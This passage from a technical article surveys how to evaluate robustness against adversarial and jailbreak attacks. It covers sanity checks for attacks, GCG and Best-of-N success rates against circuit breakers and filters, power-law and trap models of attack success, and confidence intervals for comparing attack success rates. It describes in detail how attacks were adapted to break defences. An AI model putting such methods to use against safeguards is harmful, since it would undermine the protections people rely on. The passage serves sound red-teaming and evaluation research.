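| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The ensemble seemed robust mostly because the attack ran for too few steps. The original evaluation used ten steps of PGD, and with 100 steps the ensemble's robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero. Defensive distillation made the gradients numerically unusable under cross-entropy, so APGD with that loss failed almost completely, while APGD with DLR succeeded on every image. For the detector and deep neural rejection, which can also reject an image as suspicious, cross-entropy worked much better than DLR.

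On four of the seven defences, running both versions of APGD and taking the better result would have given a robust accuracy within two points of the fixed attack's. The other three defences use random transformations, a very jagged loss or a component without a usable gradient. On these, the standard attacks gave robust accuracies 12 to 50 points too high. Even the fixed attack on k-winners-take-all triggered some indicators, so the 9% robust accuracy it gave is probably too high as well.

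Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because other researchers had already shown the original evaluations to be wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators can detect known mistakes, but not how common such mistakes are. The indicators also correctly gave no warnings for an undefended network with a robust accuracy of zero or for an adversarially trained one with 48%.

The results on six models from research on robust classifiers, most of them from RobustBench, are harder to interpret. Only the unconstrained attack failed, on between two and ten of the ten images tested per model, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. But this failure doesn't show how far the measured robustness is from the true value. For one of these models, APGD gave a robust accuracy of 59% with cross-entropy and 55% with DLR on 100 images. The lowest figure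 Yu and Xu list for it, from a much longer combination of attacks, is 59.5%. The search was evidently imperfect, but in that case it doesn't seem to have overestimated robustness by much.

### Checks that any attack should pass

Evaluators can also look for results that would be impossible if the search were working properly. Carlini and colleagues recommend several such checks.

Giving the attacker a larger ε or more steps should not lower the ASR. Any input within a small ε is also within a larger one, so if the ASR falls as ε grows, the search is at fault. For the same reason, an attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one. If doubling the number of steps raises the ASR much, the shorter attack stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues point out that few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. However, PGD with a bad step size can pass the doubling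 test because its loss levels off too early.

An attack with no limit on the perturbation must always succeed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess what the original picture was. If a classifier's measured accuracy under such an attack is better than chance, the attack is broken.

Restarts from different random points should give similar results, and Carlini and colleagues suggest using at least ten. If one start succeeds where the others fail, more starts would probably find more successes. Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence, because they can all fail for the same reason. If the gradient is zero everywhere, for example, every restart ends where it began.

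Attacks that use gradients should also do better than attacks that don't, since they have more information. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. Even random guessing is a useful comparison. If PGD fails on an image but at least one of 100,000 random changes within the budget fools the model, something is wrong with PGD.

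*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports five of these checks for a defended image classifier:

- Accuracy was 76.81% under one step of PGD and 44.83% under 40 steps.
- Images designed to fool a different network left accuracy at 70.13%.
- As ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy fell from 44.83% to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%.
- With a very large ε, accuracy fell to zero.
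- On images where PGD had failed, 100,000 random changes found no successful attack.

The checks support the paper's conclusion that the defence doesn't mask gradients. But AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to 39.43%, so the PGD figure was at least 5.4 points too high even though PGD passed every check. Carlini and colleagues warn that even a completely ineffective defence could probably pass all of their checks.

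### Why an unlimited attack on a language model may fail

The requirement that an unlimited attack must succeed doesn't carry over directly to language models. Any useful classifier gives different labels to different images, so an attacker who can replace the whole image can always change the answer. A language model can be useful without ever giving a harmful response, so there may be no successful input to find. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) mentions the extreme case of a system that always replies "I don't know", which is perfectly safe but useless.

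For language models, the nearest equivalent to an unlimited image attack can change the vectors that represent tokens inside the model by any amount. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) used this attack as a sanity check on circuit breakers, a defence that trains a language model to interrupt its own harmful responses. The defence's inventors had reported low ASRs under such an attack. Schwinn and Geisler found this suspicious because unlimited attacks on continuous inputs had always succeeded in other fields, though they acknowledged that the comparison might not hold for language models.

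| Evaluation | ASR, Mistral 7B | ASR, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Different optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also judging 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

The rise to more than 50% is strong evidence that the original search had failed, because the new attack took no extra computation and Schwinn and Geisler did not tune it. They had noticed that the original attack was very sensitive to its step size. The rise to 100% is harder to interpret, because the attack now counted as successful if any of 20 responses was judged harmful. This gives the model more chances to produce a harmful response and the judge more chances to mislabel a harmless one. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the responses that the judge had marked as harmful and disagreed with the label on only one.

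A 100% attack success rate when the attacker can change a model's internal vectors doesn't mean that text attacks would also succeed. The result matters mostly for downloadable models, because only those give an attacker this access. Text attacks succeeded much less often against circuit breakers in the REINFORCE experiments, though the search may have missed texts that work.

### The Purple Problem

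Kim and colleagues removed one source of doubt by counting an attack as successful if the response contains the word "purple" (or "Purple"), which needs no judge. They trained three open models with about 7 billion parameters never to use the word, and all three avoided it every time on ordinary questions about purple things. GCG then found texts that made each model use it on at least 96.5% of questions.

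Next, Kim and colleagues trained the models on some of these attack texts. The trained models resisted new texts that GCG had found on their earlier versions, with an ASR of 0%. But when they ran GCG on the trained models, the ASR was 91.3% on Llama-IT, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, and 100% on Vicuna.

The table shows the number of GCG steps and the length of the added text in the attacks that worked.

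| Model | No defence | Trained to avoid the word | Also trained on attack texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100 steps, 20 tokens | 500 steps, 100 tokens | 2,300 steps, 300 tokens |
| Vicuna | 50 steps, 20 tokens | 1,000 steps, 100 tokens | 500 steps, 100 tokens |
| Llama-2-chat | 100 steps, 50 tokens | 1,500 steps, 200 tokens | no success in 3,000 steps |

An evaluator who had kept the settings that worked on the undefended models might well have concluded that training had made the models robust. Besides running a longer search, Kim and colleagues allowed longer texts, which gave GCG many more possibilities to search. The step counts worked reliably but were not the minimum needed, so they are only a rough measure of how much harder the attack became.

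On Llama-IT, the attacker's loss fell more slowly when the model had trained on more examples, but it kept falling. Texts that reached a loss of about 0.5 typically broke the model completely.

### When only an adaptive attack can tell

A loss trajectory can show that a search went wrong. If the loss never changes, the gradient may be zero. If it fluctuates, the model may be random or its loss very uneven. If it is still falling at the end, the attack needs more steps. But if the loss falls smoothly and settles at a high value, this shows only that the search has finished, not that the model is robust, because a search using a different loss might have found a successful adversarial input.

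The trajectory is even less useful when the loss doesn't include part of the defence. Kim and colleagues protected their models with filters, including one that paraphrased each prompt and one that blocked prompts that looked unnatural. Attack texts that GCG had already produced then had an ASR of 0.4% or less, although GCG had worked well on the models without the filters. Its trajectories could not have shown whether the filters were effective. After the researchers adapted the attack to each filter, the ASR was between 62.5% and 100%, depending on the filter and the model. Nasr and colleagues give a similar explanation for the near-zero ASRs first reported for most of their twelve defences. The original evaluations typically used fixed lists of attack texts or weak searches that weren't designed for the defence.

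An adaptive attack can also fail to settle whether a model is robust. With its usual prompt format, the Llama-2-chat model trained on attack texts never wrote "purple", even after 3,000 steps of GCG and many attempts by hand. The closest it came was odd capitalisations such as "PUrPLe", which don't count as successes. Kim and colleagues reached an ASR of 92.3% only by removing the prompt format the model was trained with. With the format in place, the model may be robust, or a successful attack may exist that hasn't been found yet.

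## Differences between test instances

Even when the search works properly, the same attack may succeed on one prompt in five steps and still fail on another after 100. A single score for a model has to combine these results, and each way of combining them gives some instances more weight than others.

The attack success rate (ASR) counts every instance equally but doesn't measure how far each one ended from the threshold. In the example of models A and B, both attacks on prompt 5 count equally as failures, although the final loss was 4.0 for A and 0.6 for B. The mean loss can depend almost entirely on a few resistant instances. Prompts 4 and 5 account for 7.0 of the 7.4 total of A's five final losses. If the attack on prompt 5 had ended at 8 instead of 4, A's mean loss would rise from 1.48 to 2.28, but its ASR and median loss would stay the same.

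| Summary of the final losses | A | B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.48 | 0.44 | A |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| Lowest loss | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| Highest loss | 4.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Mean of the two highest | 3.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Prompts on which the model had the higher loss | 2 | 3 | B |

A looks better on the summaries that depend mostly on the hardest prompts, and B looks better on the others.

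### Means, medians and quantile bands

An evaluator can show the spread between instances by plotting a quantile band around the median trajectory. At each step, they sort the instances by best-so-far loss and shade the range that contains the middle half. At step 100, this band runs from 0.1 to 3.0 for A but has no width for B, because B's middle three losses are all 0.4. Readers can see from the wide band that neither the mean nor the median describes A well.

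The average loss across runs can also fall gradually when no single run's loss did. Suppose the loss drops from 4 to 0 in a single step on each of five prompts, at steps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The mean loss then falls by 0.8 every 20 steps, and with hundreds of prompts it would look like a smooth decline. The median stays at 4 until step 60 and then drops to 0. Neither curve shows that every run had a single drop, so a few individual runs are worth plotting as well.

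### Ranks, worst cases and categories

Ranking the results within each instance stops one extreme loss from dominating. B had the higher loss on three of the five prompts, so it wins three to two, but its leads of 0.2 or 0.3 count as much as A's leads of 2.6 and 3.4. Ranks are safer for comparing attacks, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did, than for comparing models, because a loss of 0.4 may not mean the same thing on different models.

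A worst-case summary uses only the instance on which the model did worst. It is appropriate when the attacker would be satisfied with any one of the harmful answers. The easiest prompt took 5 steps on A and 60 on B, so B is more robust by this measure. But adding prompts to a test can never improve the worst case and may worsen it, so two worst-case figures are comparable only if they come from the same prompts. A single mistake by a judge can also decide the result.

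An overall ASR depends on the mix of categories too. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of cybercrime requests and 90% of harassment requests. A test with 40 cybercrime requests and 10 harassment requests gives an ASR of 26%, while reversing the numbers gives 74% for the same model. Reporting each category separately lets readers weight the categories by their own concerns, though each figure is then based on fewer instances.

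An evaluator can measure the effect of another factor, such as language, by comparing results within each instance. *Helpful to a Fault* does this with a Cox model, a standard method in survival analysis. The model estimates the hazard, here the chance that the next attack strategy works if all the earlier ones have failed. Each harmful task gets its own baseline hazard, so an easy task in one language is never compared with a hard task in another.

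Qwen3-Next's hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times its hazard in English, while Gemini 3 Flash's hazard in Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08 times its hazard in English. The conversations suggest that Qwen3-Next often attempted the task in Telugu but used its tools badly, so the lower hazard doesn't necessarily mean that it refused more often.

A Cox model of this kind assumes that the ratio between two hazards stays constant throughout the attack. This would be a poor assumption for A and B, because all the successes against A came in the first 20 steps and all those against B came from step 60 onwards. A single ratio would average two opposite effects.

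### When the attack minimises an average

Averaging over instances can affect the attack as well as the score. GCG can search for one text that works on many requests, usually by minimising the mean loss over them. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, point out that the search can then keep working on easy requests it has already broken. The loss on a request rarely reaches zero, even after the model has started to comply, so reducing it further still lowers the mean.

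Suppose the losses on four requests are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, and an attack succeeds when the loss is below 0.5. One change to the text would lower the first three losses to 0.1. Another would lower the fourth to 0.45 and leave the others unchanged.

| Text | Losses | Mean loss | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 | 0.60 | 75% |
| First change | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.2 | 0.38 | 75% |
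| Second change | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.45 | 0.41 | 100% |

An attack that minimises the mean picks the first change, although only the second breaks another request. Resistant requests account for most of the mean's value, but the attack chooses changes by how much they lower the mean, and the largest available reduction may come from the easy requests.

Xiao and colleagues therefore add a tail-focused loss, which is the mean over only the requests with the highest losses:

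tail-focused loss = mean loss over the hardest share h of requests

With h = 25%, this is the loss on the single hardest request in the example. It is 1.2 for both the current text and the first change, and 0.45 after the second, so the second change is better by this measure. They combine it with the ordinary mean and coverage, the share of requests whose loss is below a threshold. Coverage prevents the search from giving up many easy requests to make progress on a few hard ones.

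They divided GCG's usual 500 steps among several shorter runs and used these measures to choose between the resulting texts. On Llama 2 7B, standard GCG had an ASR of 43.7%. The divided search reached 55.0% when the final text was chosen by mean loss alone, and 78.7% when the tail-focused loss and coverage were also used. This is good evidence that relying on the mean loss led to the wrong choice of text, but it doesn't show how much each of the other two measures contributed to the gain.

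The tail-focused loss is less useful for deciding whether a model is safe, because it describes the requests on which the model was most robust. Developers usually worry more about the requests on which it failed first.

### Kaplan–Meier estimates

Waiting times need different treatment from losses because some runs are censored, and leaving those runs out makes attacks look faster than they are.

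Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) show the size of this bias in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* by simulating 1,000 waiting times from a known distribution and cutting off roughly 31% of them at random points.

| Estimate | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 16.1 | 25.0 | 35.4 |
| Censored times left out | 14.0 | 22.1 | 30.4 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 16.1 | 25.1 | 36.0 |

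Treating a censored run as a success at the step where it stopped also biases the times downwards. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) reports that most earlier work on predicting algorithm runtimes had made this mistake. The mean of 47 steps for A is therefore the mean number of steps spent within the budget, not an estimate of how long success would take.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids both errors by using each run for as long as it lasted. At every step with a success, the evaluator counts the runs still going, n, and the number that succeed at that step, d. The share of instances that survive past step t is then

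S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all success steps up to t

For A, the successes came at steps 5, 10 and 20, when five, four and three runs were still going. The surviving share after step 20 is therefore 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 40%, which matches a simple count of two survivors out of five. The two methods always agree when every unsuccessful run stops at the same budget. Every unsuccessful attack in *Helpful to a Fault* ended after ten strategies, so its Kaplan–Meier curves are the same as ordinary success curves.

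The estimate matters when runs stop at different points. Suppose the run on A's prompt 4 had crashed at step 15. Only two runs would remain at step 20, when the attack on prompt 3 succeeds. The surviving share would then be 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 30%, so the estimated ASR would be 70%. Counting the crash as a failure would give 60%, and excluding the run would give 75%.

Here 60% happens to be right, because the full run on prompt 4 never succeeded. The Kaplan–Meier estimate relies on the assumption that the crashed run was as likely to succeed as the two still going, one of which then succeeded. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, call censoring noninformative when this assumption holds. Random crashes satisfy it on average, though not in every small sample. But if an evaluator gives up on runs whose loss looks hopeless, the remaining runs are easier than the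 abandoned ones, and the estimated ASR will be too high. Spending limits can have a similar effect if resistant instances cost more per step.

Clark and colleagues also explain why survival analysis usually reports a median instead of a mean. Waiting times tend to include many short values and a few very long ones, and the long ones pull the mean upwards.

### How unequal difficulty shapes the success curve

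Differences in difficulty affect the shape of the whole success curve. The simplest case is an attack that makes independent attempts, such as Best-of-N with its random changes to a prompt. An instance on which each attempt succeeds with probability q survives N attempts with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, so for a set of instances,

share surviving N attempts = average of (1 − q)ᴺ over the instances

If q is one half for every instance, this share is 2⁻ᴺ. If q is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share is

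∫₀¹ (1 − q)ᴺ dq = 1 / (N + 1)

| Attempts | Surviving share, every q = 1/2 | Surviving share, q spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.0% |

The ASR after one attempt is 50% in both cases. In the first case, each further attempt halves the number of surviving instances. In the second, each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, because the attack succeeds early on the easy instances and the hard ones remain. Among instances that have survived ten attempts in the second case, only one in 12 is broken on the eleventh. The chance of success on each instance stays the same throughout, though an evaluator might take the falling success rate as a sign that the attack was becoming less effective.

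#### Where power laws come from

The share 1/(N + 1) is close to a power law, in which the surviving share is proportional to N raised to a fixed negative power. Feng and colleagues derive a more general version by assuming that q follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The surviving share is then

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / ( Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N) ) ≈ c · N^(−α)

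where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and c = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β). An even spread is the case α = β = 1, which gives 1/(N + 1) exactly.

The exponent α depends on how many instances have a q close to zero. The smaller α is, the more of these there are and the more slowly the curve rises. Halving the survivors takes twice as many attempts if α is 1, four times as many if it is 0.5, and 16 times as many if it is 0.25. (The paper says in one place that a small α makes the risk grow rapidly, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

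Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from real Best-of-N attacks on several leading models with 159 harmful requests. On each request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for a single instance predicts. But for most of the models, the average over requests followed a power law.

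They also proved that the distribution doesn't have to be a Beta. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of q near zero is proportional to q^(b − 1). The shape of the distribution elsewhere makes no difference when N is large, because the attack has already succeeded on instances with larger q. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law, but it fits this explanation. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the curve, and it rose faster than a power law.

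#### Predicting a larger budget

The hardest instances make it difficult to predict the ASR at a large budget from results at a small one. The obvious method, measuring q for each request over 100 attempts and putting it into the formula, gives a q of zero to any request with no successes. This treats the request as if no attack on it could ever succeed, when its true q might be 1 in 300.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR after 1,000, the obvious method was wrong by 12.0 percentage points on average and almost always too low. Fitting a Beta distribution to all the requests together reduced the average error to 1.7 points. Their best version predicts the share of requests that survive N attempts by multiplying the share measured after n attempts by (n/N)^α. For example, if 40% of requests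 survive 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 13% should survive 1,000.

One of the harder cases was random spelling changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where the true ASR after 1,000 attempts was 88.6%. The obvious method predicted 67.0%. The Beta fit predicted 82.5%, which was closer but still missed about a third of the remaining rise.

### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation. The paper borrows a model from the physics of glasses, in which particles escape from traps of random depth. A language model's refusal is the trap, and each response is an attempt to get out. The chance of a harmful response to one altered version of a prompt is

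p = exp( −(a + h/T) )

with a maximum of 1. Here a is a barrier that belongs to the prompt, h is a random barrier that depends on how the attack altered the prompt, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's responses are. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across prompts and versions.

The success curve depends on each prompt's effective barrier, which is minus the logarithm of its average p. In the trap model, effective barriers roughly follow a normal distribution, so the success rates roughly follow a log-normal distribution. This distribution has fewer extremely resistant prompts than a Beta distribution, so the success curve has no fixed exponent. It looks like a power law over any short range of N, but the exponent gradually increases with N.

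Biroli tested this with 400 harmful prompts on two Qwen2.5 models, varying each prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. A trap model fitted to the first 100 versions of each prompt predicted the surviving share at up to 10,000 versions. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta fit.

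The result on the 7-billion-parameter model is more convincing than the one on the 3-billion-parameter model, because the two predictions diverged within a few hundred attempts. On the smaller model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. By the time they differed, the surviving share of prompts was below 0.1%, or less than half a prompt out of 400.

#### The hardest prompt

Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of prompts in the test. A finite list has one hardest prompt, and once attacks have almost certainly succeeded on all the others, the curve depends on that prompt alone. The probability that a single prompt resists every attempt falls exponentially, so the whole curve becomes exponential too. When the analysis used random subsets of the prompts, larger subsets followed the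 predicted curve for longer before becoming exponential. The same effect may explain why the curve for Llama 3 8B rose so fast.

The choice of judge affects this part of the curve most, because a few false positives can make a very resistant prompt look breakable. Biroli used the automatic judge Granite Guardian for the main results, and people agreed with only 14% of its positive verdicts on the smaller Qwen model. Under that judge, the attack succeeded on every prompt at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts. When a second judge also had to agree, the attack never succeeded on 39 of the 400 prompts. The shape of the curve seems more reliable than its height, because the trap model still predicted better than the Beta fit under stricter judging.

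#### Spread and censoring

In the trap model, two models with similar average barriers can rank in opposite orders at different budgets. Llama 3.1 8B had a mean effective barrier of 2.75 with a standard deviation of 1.89, while the smaller Qwen model had a mean of 3.07 and a standard deviation of only 0.55. By the model's formulas, these figures give Llama an ASR of about 20% on the first attempt and 86% after 100. Qwen's would be about 5% and 97%. Llama has more prompts that fall at once and more that hold out for a long time. (The amount of noise was different for each model, so this illustrates the effect of spread and is not a fair ranking of the two.)

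The trap model also shows that dropping resistant prompts makes attacks look more successful than they are. Biroli first fitted each prompt separately, which meant leaving out those with fewer than three successes. On Llama this kept 80 of 100 prompts and gave a mean barrier of 2.05. Including the others as censored observations raised the mean to 2.75. The estimated success rate of a typical attempt fell from about 13% to 6%.

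### Why gradient steps may behave differently

These formulas don't necessarily apply to the steps of a gradient-based attack. Each GCG step starts from the text the previous step produced, so the chance of success changes during the search. It may be close to zero for 50 steps and then rise quickly as the loss nears the threshold, or stay at zero because the search is stuck. Biroli says that the trap model doesn't describe iterative attacks such as GCG.

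The success curve can show that attempts are not independent. If attempts are independent and each instance has a fixed q, the chance that the next attempt breaks a remaining instance can stay the same or fall as the easier instances are broken, but it can't rise. Against B, the attack had no successes in the first 59 steps and then four in the next 31. Independent attempts would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

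A GCG curve can look like a power law because instances differ in difficulty or because progress slows within each run. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator can restart the whole attack several times on each instance from independent random starting points. The formulas then apply, with N as the number of complete runs and q as the chance that one run succeeds within its step budget.

### Variation between instances and between seeds

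Results can also vary between restarts on the same instance, because the random seed determines the starting text and the candidates that the attack tries. With one run per instance, an evaluator can't tell whether an attack failed because the instance was hard or because the seed was unlucky.

Suppose an attack has an ASR of 50% against two models, E and F, on the same ten prompts. On E, it succeeds on five prompts with every seed and never on the other five, while on F it succeeds on every prompt with half the seeds. One run per prompt could easily give the same results for both models, so telling them apart requires restarting the attack on each prompt with different seeds.

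For a yes-or-no result, the total variance is the sum of a part due to seeds and a part due to instances:

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

where q is the success rate on one instance over many seeds and p is the average of q over all instances. The total is 0.25 for both models. On E it all comes from differences between prompts, and on F it all comes from the seeds. Running more seeds on the same prompts reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. To learn how E would do on harmful requests in general, an evaluator needs more prompts.

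Papers often report a mean and a margin without making clear which kind of variation the margin covers. Xiao and colleagues state that their margins are standard deviations over three seeds. The 1.2-point margin on their 43.7% result for standard GCG therefore measures how much the result changes when the search is restarted on the same requests, not how much it would change with a different set of requests.

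Seeds matter even more when an attack uses one text for every request, because an unlucky seed then affects all the results. In one of these experiments, texts found with a variant of GCG on Llama 2 had a mean ASR of 40.8% on Qwen2 7B, with a standard deviation of 30.9 points across the three seeds. On Vicuna, texts from the same search averaged 76.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Each figure comes from 200 requests, but the three seeds give only three observations of the search's effect on Qwen2.

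When an attack samples many responses, results also vary between responses to the same text. Suppose 10% of the altered versions of a prompt always work and the rest never do. Sampling ten responses to one random version gives at least one success 10% of the time, while sampling one response to each of ten random versions does so 65% of the time. Because the same number of responses can give such different success rates, an evaluator should record the prompt, version and seed that produced each response.

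## Deciding whether two robustness scores differ

After 100 steps, the attack success rate (ASR) is 60% against A and 80% against B. Each figure comes from five prompts with one run per prompt, so a different five prompts or a different random seed might have reversed the order. To decide whether two scores really differ, an evaluator has to estimate how much each would change if they repeated the test. That estimate depends on which parts of the test they would repeat.

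### What an interval covers

| Source of error | What an evaluator would repeat to measure it |
|---|---|
| Choice of instances | The test, on new prompts or images |
| Attack seed | The attack, on the same instances from new starting points |
| Sampled responses | The model's responses to the same attack texts |
| Judge | The verdicts on the same responses, by other judges or by people |
| Model training | The training of the model, with a new seed |

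A confidence interval covers only the sources of variation present in its data. Suppose an evaluator attacks 200 prompts once each, with a separate seed and one sampled response per prompt. An ordinary interval for a proportion then covers variation from the choice of prompts, the seeds and the sampled responses. If the attack uses the same text for every prompt, the interval leaves out variation between seeds, because all 200 results share one seed. If the evaluator instead runs ten seeds on the same 200 prompts and calculates an interval from the ten attack success rates, that interval covers seeds and responses but not the choice of prompts.

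None of these intervals fully accounts for the judge's errors. Random mistakes add to the variation between outcomes, but a judge that counts too many harmless responses as successful attacks raises every measured success rate and needn't widen the interval. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore the training seed, but someone claiming that one training method produces more robust models than another needs several models trained with each.

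*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a test's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, and its uncertainty interval is wider because it has to allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People who compare robustness scores usually care about generalized accuracy, since attackers don't restrict themselves to the prompts in a benchmark.

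A confidence interval that leaves out the choice of judge can be much too narrow. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge the safety of 141 responses, using five versions of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats of each combination. Disagreements between judges about particular responses made up 44% of the variance, compared with less than 5% for the wording of the instructions. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored these choices contained the true value only 80% of the time. Adding more responses makes this coverage worse, because the interval narrows while the error from relying on one judge stays the same. The 44% is specific to this test, in which 94% of verdicts were "safe", and a different statistical model put the share at 87%. Both figures still suggest that adding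 a second judge would help more than improving the first judge's instructions.

### Wilson intervals

The textbook 95% interval for a success rate p̂ = k/n is

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends intervals of this kind for language model evaluations. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. With only five results, this approximation can be poor. The interval for B runs from 45% to 115%, even though the score cannot exceed 100%.

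Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that the formula is unreliable below a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

centre = ( p̂ + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

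half-width = z / ( 1 + z²/n ) × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² )

with z = 1.96. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors of p. The difference from the textbook formula is that it calculates the standard error from p, not from the observed rate.

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| A after 100 steps, 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% |
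| B after 100 steps, 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% |
| B after 50 steps, 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% |

The textbook formula fails worst in the last row, where five failed attacks give an interval of exactly 0%, as if they proved that the attack never works. Miller and Bowyer et al. agree about evaluations with thousands of questions, where the textbook and Wilson intervals are almost the same. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason not to use it every time.

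Jailbreak benchmarks typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). Most are small enough for sampling error to matter. With 75 successes on 150 prompts, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many papers use only part of a benchmark. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them.

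They also give reasons for using small datasets. GCG needs so much computation per prompt that a benchmark ten times larger would exclude many academic groups. A small sample is also enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on 50 prompts out of 50, the Wilson interval is 93% to 100%, so the model is clearly vulnerable. But 50 prompts are too few to rank two defences whose ASRs differ by five points.

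### Paired comparisons

The Wilson intervals for A and B overlap, but the models could still differ. The evaluation used the same five prompts for both, so an evaluator can compare the results prompt by prompt. After 100 steps, the attack had succeeded against both models on prompts 1, 2 and 3 and against neither on prompt 5, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from prompt 4.

McNemar's test uses only the instances on which the outcomes differ. If the models were equally robust, each of these would be as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. A single differing instance always favours one model, so the result on prompt 4 is no evidence of a difference. After 50 steps, the attack had succeeded on three prompts against A and none against B. Three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so this 60-point gap isn't convincing either. With five prompts, no result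 could reach the usual 5% level, because even five tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time.

Pairing is more useful with larger samples. Suppose an attack on 200 prompts has an ASR of 50% against model G and 58% against model H. It succeeds only against H on 28 prompts and only against G on 12. If an evaluator treats the two ASRs as coming from separate samples, the difference is 8 ± 10 points and could easily be chance. The paired interval is 8 ± 6 points, which excludes zero. Miller gives the general formula:

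variance of the difference = ( Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) ) / n

where the variances and covariance are those of the scores on individual prompts. The covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. Pairing then removes some of the noise at no cost.

Miller also explains how to choose the sample size in advance. For yes-or-no outcomes, if the models differ on a share d of prompts and the true gap in ASR is δ, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level needs about

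n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

prompts. If the outcomes differ on 20% of prompts, this is about 150 prompts for a 10-point gap and 620 for a 5-point gap. Miller's own example, with continuous scores, gives 969 questions for a 3-point gap, but there is a slip in the arithmetic. Two scores with variance 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 have a difference with variance 1/12, not 1/9, which reduces the answer to about 727. That is still more than most jailbreak benchmarks contain.

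A comparison between two papers loses the benefit of pairing if they use different subsets of a benchmark or publish only the overall ASR. Beyer and colleagues add that inconsistent subsets don't reduce total computation, because later researchers have to rerun every earlier method on their own prompts.

### Bootstrapping trajectories

There is no simple formula for the uncertainty in a median loss trajectory, the area under a success curve or the computation needed to reach an ASR of 50%. The bootstrap can handle all of these:

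1. Draw instances at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn instance, take the complete trajectory from every seed.
3. Recalculate the summary, such as the median loss at each step.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

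To compare two models, the evaluator scores both on the same resampled instances and records the difference between their scores for each resample. A's mean final loss is 1.04 higher than B's, but the bootstrap interval for this difference runs from about −0.3 to 2.5. About 8% of the resamples contain neither prompt 4 nor prompt 5, and B has the higher mean loss in all of them.

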